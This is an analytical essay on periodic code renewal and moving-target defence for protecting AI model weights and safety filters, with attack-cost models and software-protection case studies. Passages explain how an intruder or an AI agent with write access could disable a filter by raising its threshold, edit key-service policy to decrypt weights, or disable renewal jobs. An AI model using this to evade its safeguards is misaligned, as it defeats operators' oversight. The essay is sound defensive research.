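# Periodic code renewal as a defence for AI model weights and safety checks

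## Code renewal and what can be tampered with in an AI service

Moving-target defence is a family of computer-security methods that change a running system over time, so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date or their control over it ends. One of these methods is code renewal, in which the operator replaces deployed code with a new copy or version, on a schedule or after some event. Researchers developed most of these methods for ordinary servers, desktop programs and networks. An AI service runs on similar systems, but it also holds weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and usually has safety filters, which block requests and answers that break a policy. An intruder may want to copy the weights, or to tamper, meaning to change code, weights or settings without permission, perhaps so that a filter lets through what it used to block.

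### The path of a request

When a user sends a question to a hosted chat model, the systems that handle it vary by provider. Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d*, a guide to serving models on Kubernetes (a common system for running software across many machines), describes one arrangement.

The question arrives at a gateway, which reads the name of the requested model and looks up the question's destination in its routing rules. In one of Google's examples, the rules send 90% of a chatbot's traffic to the current model and 10% to a newer version on trial. Anyone who can edit the rules can change that split, or send requests for one model to servers running another, without altering any code or weights.

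The gateway also hands the question to an input filter, and later does the same with the answer. Filters have settings as well as code. The one in *PGuard* (2026) sits inside the serving engine and scores the text as it streams past. It flags a position $t$ when

$$P_c(y \mid x_{1:t}) \geq \tau_{c,y},$$

that is, when the estimated probability that the text so far belongs to unsafe category $y$, under checking task $c$, reaches a threshold $\tau$. Questions and answers have separate thresholds, and the operator decides whether a flag stops the output or only produces a report. An intruder who sets a threshold above 1 has switched off that check, and every program file on the machine still matches the original. The design in *SAFESHIELD* (2026) likewise keeps moderation rules and thresholds in configuration files, so that the operator can revise the safeguards without retraining the model.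 The same convenience is open to anyone else who can write to those files.

A component called the endpoint picker then chooses a server based on load and which servers have already processed similar text. That server runs an inference engine. llm-d's *Architecture*, which documents the open-source project underneath Google's gateway, lists three engines: vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. The engine loads the weights and does the arithmetic on accelerators, the specialised chips that make large models usable. The engine, drivers and firmware make up the inference stack.

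The weights can stay encrypted most of the time, but not while the model is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how a careful operator would load them. The encrypted file is kept in storage, and a separate key service holds the key. The server sends the key service an attestation, which is signed evidence of which code it has loaded, and gets the key only if that code is on the approved list. Running the model requires unencrypted weights because computing on encrypted data is still too slow for models of this size. The weights are therefore readable in the accelerator's memory and, in some designs, in the main processor's memory too. An attacker who can edit the key service's policy can also bypass the server by giving themselves permission to decrypt the weights.

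The layers beneath the AI service can also be attacked. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's encrypted service, lists the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), the orchestration layer and the load balancer as separate points of attack. In a conventional deployment, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. Cohere's service uses hardware isolation to keep out these layers and the provider, and its clients do not connect if attestation reveals substituted code. The infrastructure operator can still stop or restart the machines, which matters for code renewal because it works by restarting machines.

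### Who the attackers are

Attackers can steal model weights in many ways besides the one most people picture, an outsider using a software exploit. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 methods in nine categories, which include stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-in. Replacing code does nothing directly to stop most of these.

The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a concern. An insider may hold valid credentials for the key service, or may be able to commit changes to the source code used to make every new copy, in which case renewal will install the change. Insiders can also take some information that is never stored in one piece on a server. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts weights, which are a single digital object, with research ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people and can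 sometimes be revealed in a short conversation.

If a supplier is compromised, an operator's own updates can install malicious code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a gateway package for AI services, were live for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026 on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The developers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build process. Customers who ran the official packaged image were not affected, because that image fixes the exact version of each component. A scheduled renewal job that fetched the newest release during those 40 minutes would have installed the malware.

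Model files are also part of an AI service's supply chain. According to *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could publish a malicious model on the sharing site Hugging Face and run code on vLLM servers that loaded it. The attack worked only if the operator ran Python in its optimised mode, because that mode skips assertions, and vLLM relied on an assertion as a security check.

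The newest kind of attacker is an AI agent with write access to the code. The agent is a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, using permissions that someone gave it, which puts it in roughly the same position as an insider. It might do harm because an outsider has slipped instructions into something it reads, or because training left it with aims its operator did not intend. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) cites a report that AI generates roughly 40% of the daily code at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. It also cites Anthropic's finding that AI worked with 80–90% autonomy in an espionage campaign, with only four to six human interventions. Neither example involves an agent sabotaging the service it runs on, but they suggest that agents already have the access and much of the skill to do so.

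### What can move

Ward, Gomez and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of Cyber Moving Targets*, count as a moving-target technique anything that hampers attacks by making a system "less homogeneous, static, or deterministic". They and Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016), in *Moving Target Techniques*, all working at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, sort the techniques by the layer that moves:

- **Data:** the format or encoding of what a program stores, for instance the number by which Linux recognises a privileged user.
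- **Software:** the program's own instructions, their order and their grouping.
- **Runtime environment:** what the operating system presents to the program. Address-space layout randomisation, which puts a program's parts at unpredictable places in memory, belongs here, and most computers and phones already use it.
- **Platform:** the operating system or processor on which the program runs.
- **Network:** addresses and protocols.

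Code renewal does not fit neatly into one of these categories. Ward and colleagues classify a scheme for continuous software updates under software, but they put SCIT, which keeps returning servers to a clean image, under platforms. An ordinary restart also reshuffles memory addresses, which changes the runtime environment. None of this changes the data, which in this classification includes the weights, so the fresh server loads the same numbers as the old one. Any backdoor planted during training is loaded with them. Lee lists signed images, reproducible builds and key rotation as defences for the serving layers, but lists no run-time defence against tampering during training, because the weights are already frozen at run time.

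The layers also affect different stages of an attack, which Ward and colleagues divide into reconnaissance, access, exploit development, launch and persistence. Changing a program so that it differs from the copy the attacker studied interferes with exploit development and launch. Returning a machine to a clean image interferes with persistence, but may barely hinder an attacker who has everything needed to launch again.

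According to Ward and colleagues, an attacker can defeat movement in four ways: by repeating the attack many times, predicting the movement, limiting it (for example, by filling up memory so that few random positions remain), or disabling it. Disabling looks the most worrying for a hosted model, since an insider or an agent with write access could edit the renewal job. Prediction is a problem for any periodic defence. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues argue in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) that deterministic movement loses its advantage because a patient attacker will learn the pattern. If a server restarts at three every morning, for example, an attacker can break in just after three and have almost a day before the next restart.

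### Four operations on one server

People use "updating" for several operations that affect an attacker differently. A flaw in vLLM helps to distinguish them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, when a client sent an invalid image to a version between 0.8.3 and the fix in 0.14.1, the server returned an error message containing one of its memory addresses. That reduced the number of guesses needed to find the randomised memory layout from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit a second bug, in a third-party JPEG2000 image decoder, to run commands on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the combination critical.

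Suppose an attacker has done this to a server running version 0.14.0, left behind a hidden program to keep access, and copied the credential the server uses to fetch its weights.

| Operation | The flaw | The foothold | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to 0.14.1 | Gone | Remains | This exploit is useless; the stolen credential works |
| Reinstall 0.14.0 | Remains | Gone, where the reinstall overwrites it | Exploit and credential both work |
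| Install a diversified 0.14.0 | Remains | As for a reinstall | Details of the old program's layout expire; the credential works |
| Change the credential | Remains | Remains | The stolen credential is useless |

Patching a vulnerability stops new attackers from using it, but a program already hidden on the machine keeps running if the operator upgrades only one package. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that, where attestation guards the weights, attackers could start up a retired, vulnerable version and use it to decrypt the model. The operator therefore has to revoke the old version's access to the key as well as stop running it.

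Reinstalling the same code removes the intruder but leaves the flaw in place. The restart changes the memory addresses, so the attacker needs one more broken image. A reinstall also cleans only what it overwrites. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807*, from Croatia's computer emergency team, describes another vLLM flaw, fixed in 0.14.0, that let code in a model's repository run while the server was starting, before it handled any request. If an affected version loaded a poisoned repository stored outside the clean software image, every scheduled restart would run the attacker's code again.

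**Diversification** means generating versions of a program that do the same job but differ internally, for example by having the compiler choose different instructions or place them differently. Okhravi and colleagues expect an exploit built for one version to be unlikely to work against another, but the programmer's mistake remains in every version. Every version compiled from vLLM 0.14.0 would presumably return a memory address when sent a broken image, and how much that helped the attacker would depend on what else had changed. Leaks are a general weakness of the method. In Okhravi and colleagues' analysis of Linux's main system library, one timing measurement narrowed the candidates to ten or fewer for 45% of the functions. Diversification also needs source code. vLLM's is public, but Cohere notes that some of the firmware lower in the stack is closed-source.

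**Changing a secret** cuts off whoever stole the old one, unless they are still on the machine and can read the new one as easily as the server can, so the order of work matters. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reported that the security company Sonatype told affected organisations to remove the package, replace every exposed credential and look for anything the attackers had left behind. Sonatype added that rebuilding from a known clean state was often safest. A new key does not protect weights that someone has already copied and decrypted.

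If an operator only reinstalls the software on a timer, an attacker can get back in by repeating the same attack. The attacker has to find a new way in if the operator reinstalls from a clean source and also patches the software and changes the keys.

### The question of cost

How much that repetition hurts an attacker depends on the re-entry cost $r$, which is what the attacker must spend to regain a lost foothold. Let $c$ be the operator's cost for one renewal. Over a period $T$ with a renewal interval $I$, an attacker who needs to stay on the server throughout spends roughly $(T/I)\,r$ after the first break-in, while the operator spends $(T/I)\,c$ whether or not there is an attacker. Halving the interval doubles both amounts and leaves their ratio at $r/c$. On this simple accounting, renewing the same code more often doesn't improve the operator's position against an attacker who needs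 lasting access, but raising $r$ does. A shorter interval can also help by interrupting an attack before it is finished. Theft and tampering differ here, because a thief needs the weights only once, while a disabled filter has to stay disabled.

$r$ may often be small, because re-entry may only require running a script again while the flaw is still in place. RAND similarly notes that although an exploit for the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, a state agency that already owns its tools and uses them many times pays far less for each further attack.

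Okhravi and colleagues found that varying the platform helps the defender only when the attacker must defeat every variant, and can do harm when defeating one is enough. If groups of inference servers run different variants but each holds a complete copy of the weights, a thief needs to break into only the weakest group, so the variation can make theft easier. It can still help against someone who wants to switch off a filter for all users, because that attacker has to defeat every group.

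The operator's overhead is easier to measure than the attacker's extra work, and researchers have measured it more often. Ward and colleagues report that a scheme that reboots copies of a server with fresh randomisation adds about 20% to execution time and 40% to delay, and they call the first figure very optimistic. They have less evidence about the effect on attackers. They write that a scheme for continuous software updates may force an attacker to re-analyse the program periodically, but that it is not clear this is a substantial disadvantage. The evidence still has to establish how much work renewal adds for an attacker compared with the overhead it adds for the operator.

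## How software on an untrusted machine is continuously replaced

Researchers developed continuous code renewal for programs that run on the attacker's own machine, unlike those in a data centre. Someone who cheats at an online game, for example, has the game on their own computer and can stop, read and rewrite it at leisure. This is usually called a man-at-the-end attack. Collberg's *Engineering Code Obfuscation* gives the example of a smart electricity meter. Its user could tamper with it to avoid paying, and might even manage to send disconnect commands to other people's meters. Companies that sell films or software licences have the same problem.

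### A machine the defender cannot clean

This attacker owns the machine, so they still have access to it after a clean copy of the program is restored. Renewal can only make their knowledge of the program out of date. The more common defence is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is harder to understand. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) describes three decades of such techniques and the arms race they set off. Collberg assumes that the owner of a device will eventually defeat all of them, so a defence can at best delay the attacker.

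The defender's advantage is a trusted server that supplies something the program needs. A game program, for example, has to ask the game server what is happening around the player. If the server detects tampering, it can stop answering. Viticchié, Basile and colleagues explain in *Reactive Attestation* that the response to tampering should come from the server because an attacker can find and remove any shutdown code in the program itself. But refusing to answer only works if the program depends on the server and the attacker can't build a fake one. For programs that would otherwise run alone, their tool cuts out a piece of the code and runs it on the server. This piece has to be chosen carefully, because if it always returns the same value, the attacker can record that value once and stop contacting the server.

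The defender could go further and run the whole program on the server. The user would then have no code to tamper with, but every action would wait for the network, and the server would do all the work. Continuous replacement is a compromise for programs too demanding to run entirely on the server, in which some code runs on the untrusted machine and the server keeps changing it.

### Changing faces

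*biànliǎn* (Collberg, Nagra and Snavely, 2008) describes a design of this kind, named after the quick mask changes of Sichuan opera. The design splits the program into blocks, each of which might hold a single procedure. The user's machine (the client) keeps a "bag" of blocks. It runs one block, which identifies the next. If the next block isn't in the bag, the client requests it from the server.

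The server keeps its own bag of code blocks and runs two processes on it, a mutator and a scheduler. The mutator keeps rewriting the blocks. It may merge two blocks, split one in half, or unroll a loop so that each pass arrives as a separate block with different obfuscation. The scheduler decides which blocks to send and when. It can attach them to ordinary replies. In a game, for example, a player who enters a new room might receive new code along with the list of nearby monsters. The scheduler can also send blocks the client hasn't requested.

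Some blocks detect tampering. A hashing block computes a short fingerprint of another block and sends it to the server, which checks it against the expected value. A variant runs another block on an input chosen by the server and returns the answer, which tests the code's behaviour as well as its contents. Other blocks are booby traps that crash the program or destroy its data when run. The real program never runs them, but an attacker who tries out blocks one at a time to learn their purpose may set one off.

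Other blocks stay on the server. The client sends the inputs and gets back the result, so the bag never holds the complete program. Collberg and colleagues also send blocks with deliberate bugs, which later blocks correct before the result matters. An attacker who takes a snapshot of the bag gets an incomplete, incorrect program.

The updates would achieve little if the attacker could ignore them and keep using an old version they already understood. To prevent that, the server changes its interface (the form in which it accepts requests), so that old code gets no answer. It might rename a request, reorder its arguments or split it in two. In the prototype, which ran a word-guessing game, the request `nextWord` became `getNextWord`. Ideally the attacker cannot tell which new blocks contain the change, so they must accept them all. It is less clear what stops an attacker from reading the new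 name from the new block and copying it into their modified program. A renaming as simple as the prototype's would probably barely delay them.

According to Collberg and colleagues, the level of protection depends on three things:

1. the share of the program's blocks that the server gives to the client;
2. the rate at which the server changes blocks and pushes them out;
3. the rate at which the attacker can analyse the changing program.

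The defender controls the first two, but each has drawbacks. A smaller bag and faster replacement both increase network traffic. Heavier obfuscation slows the attacker's analysis but also slows the program for honest users. The server's work grows in proportion to the number of clients, and the proposed remedy is to have randomly chosen clients check one another, which assumes that most of them are honest.

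The prototype did not test any of this. Its programmers obfuscated the code by hand and wrote the versions in advance, and the server alternated between two interfaces. Collberg and colleagues did not measure its speed or how long it delayed an attacker.

### How different the next version must be

The third quantity, the attacker's rate of analysis, depends heavily on how much of their earlier work they can reuse. Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2009), in *Remote software protection by orthogonal client replacement*, made this the centre of their design. They call a new version *orthogonal* to an old one if nothing learned from attacking the old one helps against the new one. Writing $C_i$ for the $i$-th version of the client's sensitive code, they require

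$$C_i \perp C_j \quad \text{for every } j < i.$$

The generator applies random obfuscations to the code, moves any parts that still resemble earlier versions to the server, and repeats until the new version is orthogonal to the earlier ones. It can't measure what an attacker has learned, so as a proxy it treats two versions as orthogonal if software for detecting copied code finds no similarity between them.

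The condition exempts operating system calls, library calls, and input and output, which have to stay on the client unchanged. Ceccato and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little protection if these make up most of the sensitive code. The calls are also a natural place for an attacker to start, because they show what the surrounding code is for.

Collberg, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed application tamper detection via continuous software updates*, describe a server that automatically and continuously generates new variants of the client code and sends them out. The aim is to overwhelm the attacker's ability to analyse the variants and to make tampering hard to hide. Only some of the transformations change how the client and server communicate, as biànliǎn's interface changes did. The system works on an intermediate form of the program called CIL. Cabutto, Falcarin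 and colleagues, in *Software Protection with Code Mobility*, point out that this rules out dynamically linked libraries, the separate files in which phone apps often keep their sensitive code. It also limits how small the blocks can be and how well the method combines with other protections.

Giving different users different versions at the same time also makes an attacker's work harder. *N-Version Obfuscation* (Xu, Zhou and Lyu, 2015) describes a defence against an attacker who removes a check from an app and then distributes the altered app to other people. Every client has to attach a code to each request, calculated with SHA-1, a standard function for fingerprinting data. SHA-1 works in 80 rounds, each of which uses a particular formula and constant. In this scheme, the compiler picks both at random from four options per round, so each client calculates its codes differently, and the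 server has a record of every client's choices. If someone copies one client's altered program to another machine, the codes come out wrong and the server can refuse the requests.

To tamper with $n$ machines, the attacker then needs roughly

$$c_0 + n\,(c_1 + c_2),$$

where $c_0$ is the time to work out the first attack, $c_1$ the time to get hold of the protected code on each further machine, and $c_2$ the time to alter it. Without the scheme, the attacker spends about $c_0$ and hands out copies. Much the same formula should apply to a single machine that receives $n$ versions in succession, except that $c_1$ is then close to zero because the attacker already has the machine.

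Xu and colleagues estimated this by reasoning about the steps of an attack and did not time a real one. They argue that $c_2$ is "not negligible" because the code contains overlapping checks of itself, which the attacker has to remove all at once. The attacker's total work grows in proportion to the number of versions whatever $c_2$ is, but if a script can handle each version in a second, a thousand versions take less than 17 minutes.

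### ASPIRE

*Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2020) describes a much more complete system from a European research project called ASPIRE. The system protects compiled code in phone apps that are always online, such as video players. It builds on work by Cabutto and colleagues, who remove sensitive functions from an app before anyone installs it.

When the app calls a missing function, it looks up the function's address in a table. At first the table points to a small piece of code that starts the binder. The binder gets the function from the server, puts it at an unpredictable place in memory and writes the new address into the table. Later calls go straight to the function. In the earlier system, the function stayed in memory until the app closed. ASPIRE's server can order the client to delete it, after which the binder resets the table and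 the next call fetches a different version. The client has to confirm the deletion, and the server can treat a missing confirmation as a sign of tampering. Since an attacker could save old versions to disk and run those, ASPIRE also uses attestation to check that the client is running what it has just downloaded.

A server component called the renewability manager picks the version each client gets. It can draw on a database of versions generated in advance or have new ones made on demand, which takes longer. It also decides when to renew. Abrath and colleagues prefer to make this decision on the server, because an attacker can study or subvert rules stored in the app. In the simplest arrangement, renewal doesn't involve the app's own logic. For instance, the manager might stop sending blocks to a client that fails an integrity check. Renewal can also be tied to what the app does. After a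 certain number of frames, a video company's server can make the app download a new decoder and then send frames that the old decoder can't read. This is a stronger version of biànliǎn's interface change, since an attacker who refuses the new code can't watch the rest of the film. However, programmers have to build this protection into the app itself.

Changing how the code looks does not stop every tool. In a shooting game, for example, the number that sets a wall's transparency may always lie at the end of the same chain of memory offsets, even when the code and the memory addresses have changed, so a player's tool can follow the chain and make the wall see-through. To break the chain, the defender has to rearrange the data, and every function that touches the data has to use the new layout. The server therefore has to send matching sets of code blocks, and once the app has laid out its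 data, all the code it downloads until it closes has to use that layout. So rearranging the data mostly hinders attackers who reuse a script from one run to the next, and does less against someone working within a single run.

Renewal seems most promising where the protected code only has to resist attack for a short time. White-box cryptography hides a secret key inside the code or tables that use it, so that the owner of a device can decrypt a film but not extract the key. Researchers have broken every published design, and entries to a public competition were broken within hours or days. Abrath and colleagues therefore propose using weaker, faster versions to protect short-lived keys, and having the server replace each version before anyone is likely to break it.

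The server also varies the code guards, which are functions that compute fingerprints of the running program to detect changes. More thorough guards leave fewer gaps but slow the program down more. If the server keeps changing which instructions the guards inspect, an attacker who wants to stay undetected for long has to behave as though all the guards were active, while an honest user's program is slowed by only a few.

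### What renewal cost in the tests

The project tried ASPIRE on two industrial programs. One was an Android library for playing encrypted films, written by the content-protection company Nagravision, with about 306,000 lines of code. The other was a licence manager from SafeNet Germany, with about 55,000. Both kept working with the renewable protections. The film library was a hard test because Android's media service kept starting and stopping threads and sometimes unloaded the library before it had finished loading. Abrath and colleagues did not time these programs, but noticed only a slight delay when a film or the licence manager started.

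They measured the slowdown on bzip2, a compression program with no secrets to protect. They chose functions that accounted for about 20%, 50% or 100% of its running time and made them replaceable. The server picked each new copy at random from 600 versions. The table gives the increase in running time over the unprotected program, which took 279 seconds.

| Share of running time in replaceable functions | Downloaded once, never renewed | Renewed every 5 seconds | Renewed every second |
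|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 14% | 16% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 63% | 74% |
| 100% | 12.0% | 98% | 132% |

The slowdown depends much more on which code is renewed than on how often. When the renewed code accounted for a fifth of the running time, renewing it five times as often added only two percentage points to the slowdown, most of which appeared as soon as there was any renewal at all. In the previous section's simple accounting, by contrast, halving the interval doubled the operator's overhead. Network traffic came closer to that rule, with 753 downloads per run at one-second intervals and 171 at five-second intervals. The server's processor did about 0.1–0.2% as much work as the client's.

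These figures come from an extreme case, since few defenders would renew a program's busiest functions every second. A function that runs once per film needs at most one download per film, however often the server orders its deletion. However, each function had only 600 versions. In the 20% case, only four functions were replaceable. If the downloads were spread evenly among them, a client renewing every second would receive nearly all the versions in about an hour, and an attacker could save them for study. Generating new versions on demand would avoid this but slow the response.

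Larger blocks shift the overhead to the network. In a test of white-box cryptography, each renewal downloaded about 1.14 MB of tables. Renewing them every second made a 157-second job take 14% longer, mostly because the program was waiting for data, and used 205 MB of traffic. Renewing them every five seconds made the job take 2% longer and used 37 MB.

### The attack that nobody tried

Professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own products, spent several months attacking the ASPIRE programs, but only versions without renewal. The project had scheduled the testing at the same time as the last stage of development, which included renewal.

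After the project ended, Abrath and colleagues reviewed what the testers had done to check whether renewal would have blocked particular steps. In one step, the testers ran the program repeatedly while refining a script to locate the code of interest. The researchers report that renewal countered the steps they examined, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from giving details.

That is some evidence that renewal interferes with methods attackers really use. It is much weaker evidence about the total effort an attack would take, because testers who found the code changing would have changed their methods too. They might have attacked the binder, which has to be on the client for anything else to work, or modified it to save every block that arrived. Abrath and colleagues plan for this by obfuscating the binder and combining renewal with other protections, and they advise against judging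 renewal in isolation. Combining protections makes sense as engineering, but it makes it hard to tell how much of any resistance would be due to renewal.

Frequent updates may also give information away. Coppens, De Sutter and De Bosschere note in *Protecting your software updates* that attackers often build exploits by comparing the code before and after a patch to find the flaw it repaired. ASPIRE uses their remedy, which is to change so much else at the same time that comparison tools can no longer match up the two versions. Abrath and colleagues cite tests in which this defeated such tools, but they only conjecture that attackers will find it hard to automate a workaround for the constantly changing blocks.

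Pay television offers the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Some broadcasters of live video send decryption code along with the picture and replace it as often as several times a second. An attacker has to break each version within seconds or minutes, while working on tens or hundreds of versions in parallel. Abrath and colleagues, one of whom works for Nagravision's parent group, write that this has proved strong protection in practice, though they give no figures. Broadcasters have an advantage because renewal only has to hold out for as long as the content is valuable, and a live football match is worth very little the next day.

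### Where AI models fit

A hosted chat model already works like the extreme case in which all the code stays on the server. Its users send text and get text back, so they have no program to take apart and the operator has nothing to replace on their machines. Someone who breaks into the operator's data centre does reach the code, but the operator still controls the machine and can wipe it and install new code without the intruder's cooperation. Most of ASPIRE's machinery exists because its designers could not do this on a machine the attacker controls.

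The match is closer if the operator rents its machines, because the cloud provider then physically controls them. It is closer still if weights or filters leave the operator's control altogether, for example if a company puts a model on its customers' phones or lets a partner run one in the partner's data centre.

Continuous replacement looks like a poor defence against the theft of weights from a customer's phone. All the schemes above are meant to replace software faster than an attacker can analyse it, but a thief does not need to understand the weights, only to find them in memory and copy them. The copy runs without the company's server, so the company has no service to withhold. There would also be much more data to replace. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB, about 12,000 times as much as the tables in the white-box test. Keeping part of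 the model on the server would make a stolen copy incomplete, but the phone would then need the network for every answer, which the company may have put the model on the phone to avoid.

A filter on a phone is more like the programs that ASPIRE protects, because the aim is to stop the owner from changing it. But if the filter and the model both run offline, the company has no way to make the owner accept updates. If the model is hosted, the company can also run the filter on its own server, where the user can't alter it, so there is less reason to protect a copy on the phone. Renewal is therefore most useful for apps in which the filter has to run on the device but something else of value comes from the server. Even for these apps, Abrath and colleagues mention that Apple's requirement for all executable code to be part of the app as distributed could be an obstacle on iPhones.

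In a partner's data centre, the company knows which machines it is dealing with, and there may be only a few of them. Collberg and colleagues describe a system called Pioneer, which gives stronger guarantees than biànliǎn. It times a calculation on a client whose exact processor, memory and network connection are known to the server. They consider it suitable for private networks, such as the links between a bank and its cash machines. But Pioneer also assumes that the client can't get help from another computer during the test, which is hard to ensure in a data centre full of computers.

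Hardware isolation, which Cohere uses to shut out the infrastructure provider, is the more obvious choice for a partner's machines. Abrath and colleagues left hardware protection out of ASPIRE partly because many cheap devices lack it, which matters less in a data centre. Their other reason, that flaws in hardware defences are often difficult or impossible to repair, still applies, and every system that relies on the flawed hardware stays exposed. Renewable software could then serve as a second layer, provided that the partner still needed something from the company's server.

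## How often code must change to spoil an attack in preparation

Someone who attacks a server from outside has to learn about the running copy of its program by sending it requests and watching what comes back, whereas the owner of a phone or a smart meter can take the device's program apart at leisure. If the operator changes the server's program after the attacker has learned something but before they use it, the attacker has to start again. The time between learning something and using it ranges from milliseconds to days, depending on the attack, and some attacks don't depend on anything that renewal changes.

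### Five ways to attack a secret

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) models a service with a flaw known to the attacker but not the defender. Before starting the service, the defender picks a random secret key $k$ and uses it to transform the program. Normal requests still get the same answers, but the attacker's standard exploit now does something less harmful, such as crashing the program. To break in, the attacker has to build an exploit that fits $k$. If they launch it at time $t_1$ and it takes $t_e$ to work, the defender has to change the key before $t_1 + t_e$.

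The most common transformation is address-space layout randomisation. When a program starts, the operating system adds a random offset to the addresses of the program's large blocks of memory, such as its shared libraries, so an exploit that jumps to a fixed address lands in the wrong place. The usual version doesn't change the layout inside each block, so an attacker who learns one address can work out the others in that block.

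Instruction-set randomisation scrambles a program's instructions with a key and unscrambles each one just before it runs. Code that an attacker injects was never scrambled, so unscrambling turns it into nonsense and the program will probably crash. Simple versions use XOR, an operation on bits that cancels itself out when applied twice with the same key.

Evans and colleagues sort attacks on such defences into five classes:

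| Attack | How it works | What changing the key adds |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses only things that the key doesn't affect | Nothing |
| Deputy | Makes the program apply the key to the attacker's data | Nothing |
| Brute force | Guesses the whole key until a guess works | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Gets the program to reveal the secret, then attacks | May stop the attack if changes are very frequent |
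| Incremental | Finds the key one piece at a time | Potentially a lot |

### Attacks that renewal hardly affects

Instruction-set randomisation does not stop return-oriented programming, in which the attacker injects no code but strings together fragments of the program's own, because the program unscrambles those fragments as usual. Neither kind of randomisation stops SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input, because the mistake is in the application's logic. Changing the key every second would not stop either attack. Much of the tampering described in the first section would also get past both kinds of randomisation. An intruder who can raise a filter's threshold in a configuration file, or who has a stolen credential for the key service, doesn't need to know any memory addresses.

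Deputy attacks work because the program has to contain both the key and the code that applies it. If an attacker can steer the program into that code, it will transform their data with whatever key is current. In a related trick, called a partial overwrite, the attacker changes only the last byte of an address stored in memory and leaves the random part as it was. This redirects the program to a nearby function without the attacker learning where either function is.

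For brute force, the effect of renewal follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely keys. If the key never changes, the attacker tries each one once, and the right key is equally likely to come up at any point in the sequence. The expected number of guesses is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + K}{K} = \frac{K+1}{2}.$$

If the operator picks a new key at random from $K$ possibilities after every guess, the attacker cannot use past failures to rule out keys. Each guess succeeds with probability $1/K$, so the attacker needs $K$ guesses on average. With a fixed key, the average is $(K+1)/2$. Renewal therefore multiplies the expected number of guesses by $2K/(K+1)$, which is always less than two, and no renewal schedule can do better. Making the key one bit longer has the same effect without any renewal.

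Doubling the time an attack takes matters little if that time was short. Evans and colleagues cite an attack on an Apache web server whose library addresses had only 16 bits of randomness. The attack took 216 seconds on average, so the fastest possible renewal would have stretched it to about seven minutes. Attackers can also make one guess cover many keys. If they put 127 do-nothing instructions in front of their injected code, a jump to any of 128 addresses will reach it, which removes up to seven bits of randomness. Attacks on web browsers have used scripts to fill much of the memory with copies of such code, and often succeed at the first attempt.

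### When one answer gives the secret away

The attack on vLLM in the first section, which relied on a leaked memory address, was a probing attack. Software can turn a leaked address into an exploit automatically, so Evans and colleagues estimate the delay between the leak and the attack at about two network round trips. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, an operator who changes the layout every hour will interrupt about one attempt in 36,000.

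Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues therefore dropped the timer in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (2015). Their system, TASR, protects C programs on Linux. When a program asks for input after sending any output, TASR moves the program's code to a new random place before delivering the input. A helper then corrects every stored reference to the old place. An outsider can learn an address only from output and use it only through input, so the address is always out of date by the time they can act on it. The researchers tried a published attack tool on a vulnerable version of the Nginx web server protected by TASR, and the tool failed in the first of its six stages.

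TASR moves only code because C programs mix addresses and ordinary numbers so freely that the system can't identify which stored values it would have to correct if it also moved data. An attacker who finds where the program stores a reference to code can sometimes still use that reference, and partial overwrites still work.

Bigelow and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.1% and a worst case of 10.1%, but these figures are probably a poor guide to the slowdown on a busy server. Their benchmark programs spend nearly all their time calculating, and eight of the 11 moved their code six times or fewer in the whole run. The program with the worst slowdown moved its code only twice, so the overhead must have come mostly from keeping track of the references. A web server would move its code for almost every request, which the researchers acknowledge their benchmark doesn't capture. They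 also compiled the unprotected programs with a setting that preserves debugging information. Released software is usually better optimised, so the comparison may hide some of the overhead.

### Finding a key piece by piece

In an incremental attack, each successful probe reveals part of the secret. In one such attack on instruction-set randomisation, the attacker guesses enough of the key to inject a very short instruction that jumps back to itself. The program crashes if the guess is wrong and hangs if it is right. The attacker can tell the difference from outside and goes on to the next part of the key. This works on servers that handle requests in child processes, because a replacement for a crashed child inherits the same key from its parent.

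Suppose the key has $b$ fragments with $s$ possible values each. Brute force has to search $s^b$ keys, but the incremental attacker needs at most $bs$ probes. For a four-byte key found one byte at a time ($b = 4$, $s = 256$), that is 1,024 probes instead of 4.3 billion. The attacker needs 514 probes on average, or 128.5 per byte.

To see what renewal does, let $L$ be the number of probes the whole attack takes. Each fragment takes between 1 and $s$ probes, all equally likely, so

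$$p(L) = \frac{N(L)}{s^b}, \qquad N(L) = \sum_{t=0}^{b} (-1)^t \binom{b}{t}\binom{L - ts - 1}{b-1}.$$

Here $N(L)$ is the number of ways to divide $L$ probes among the $b$ fragments. The term for $t=0$ counts all the divisions, and the later terms correct for those that give some fragment more than $s$ probes. A binomial coefficient counts as zero when its upper number is smaller than its lower one. The chance of finishing within $m$ probes is

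$$P(m) = \sum_{L=b}^{m} p(L).$$

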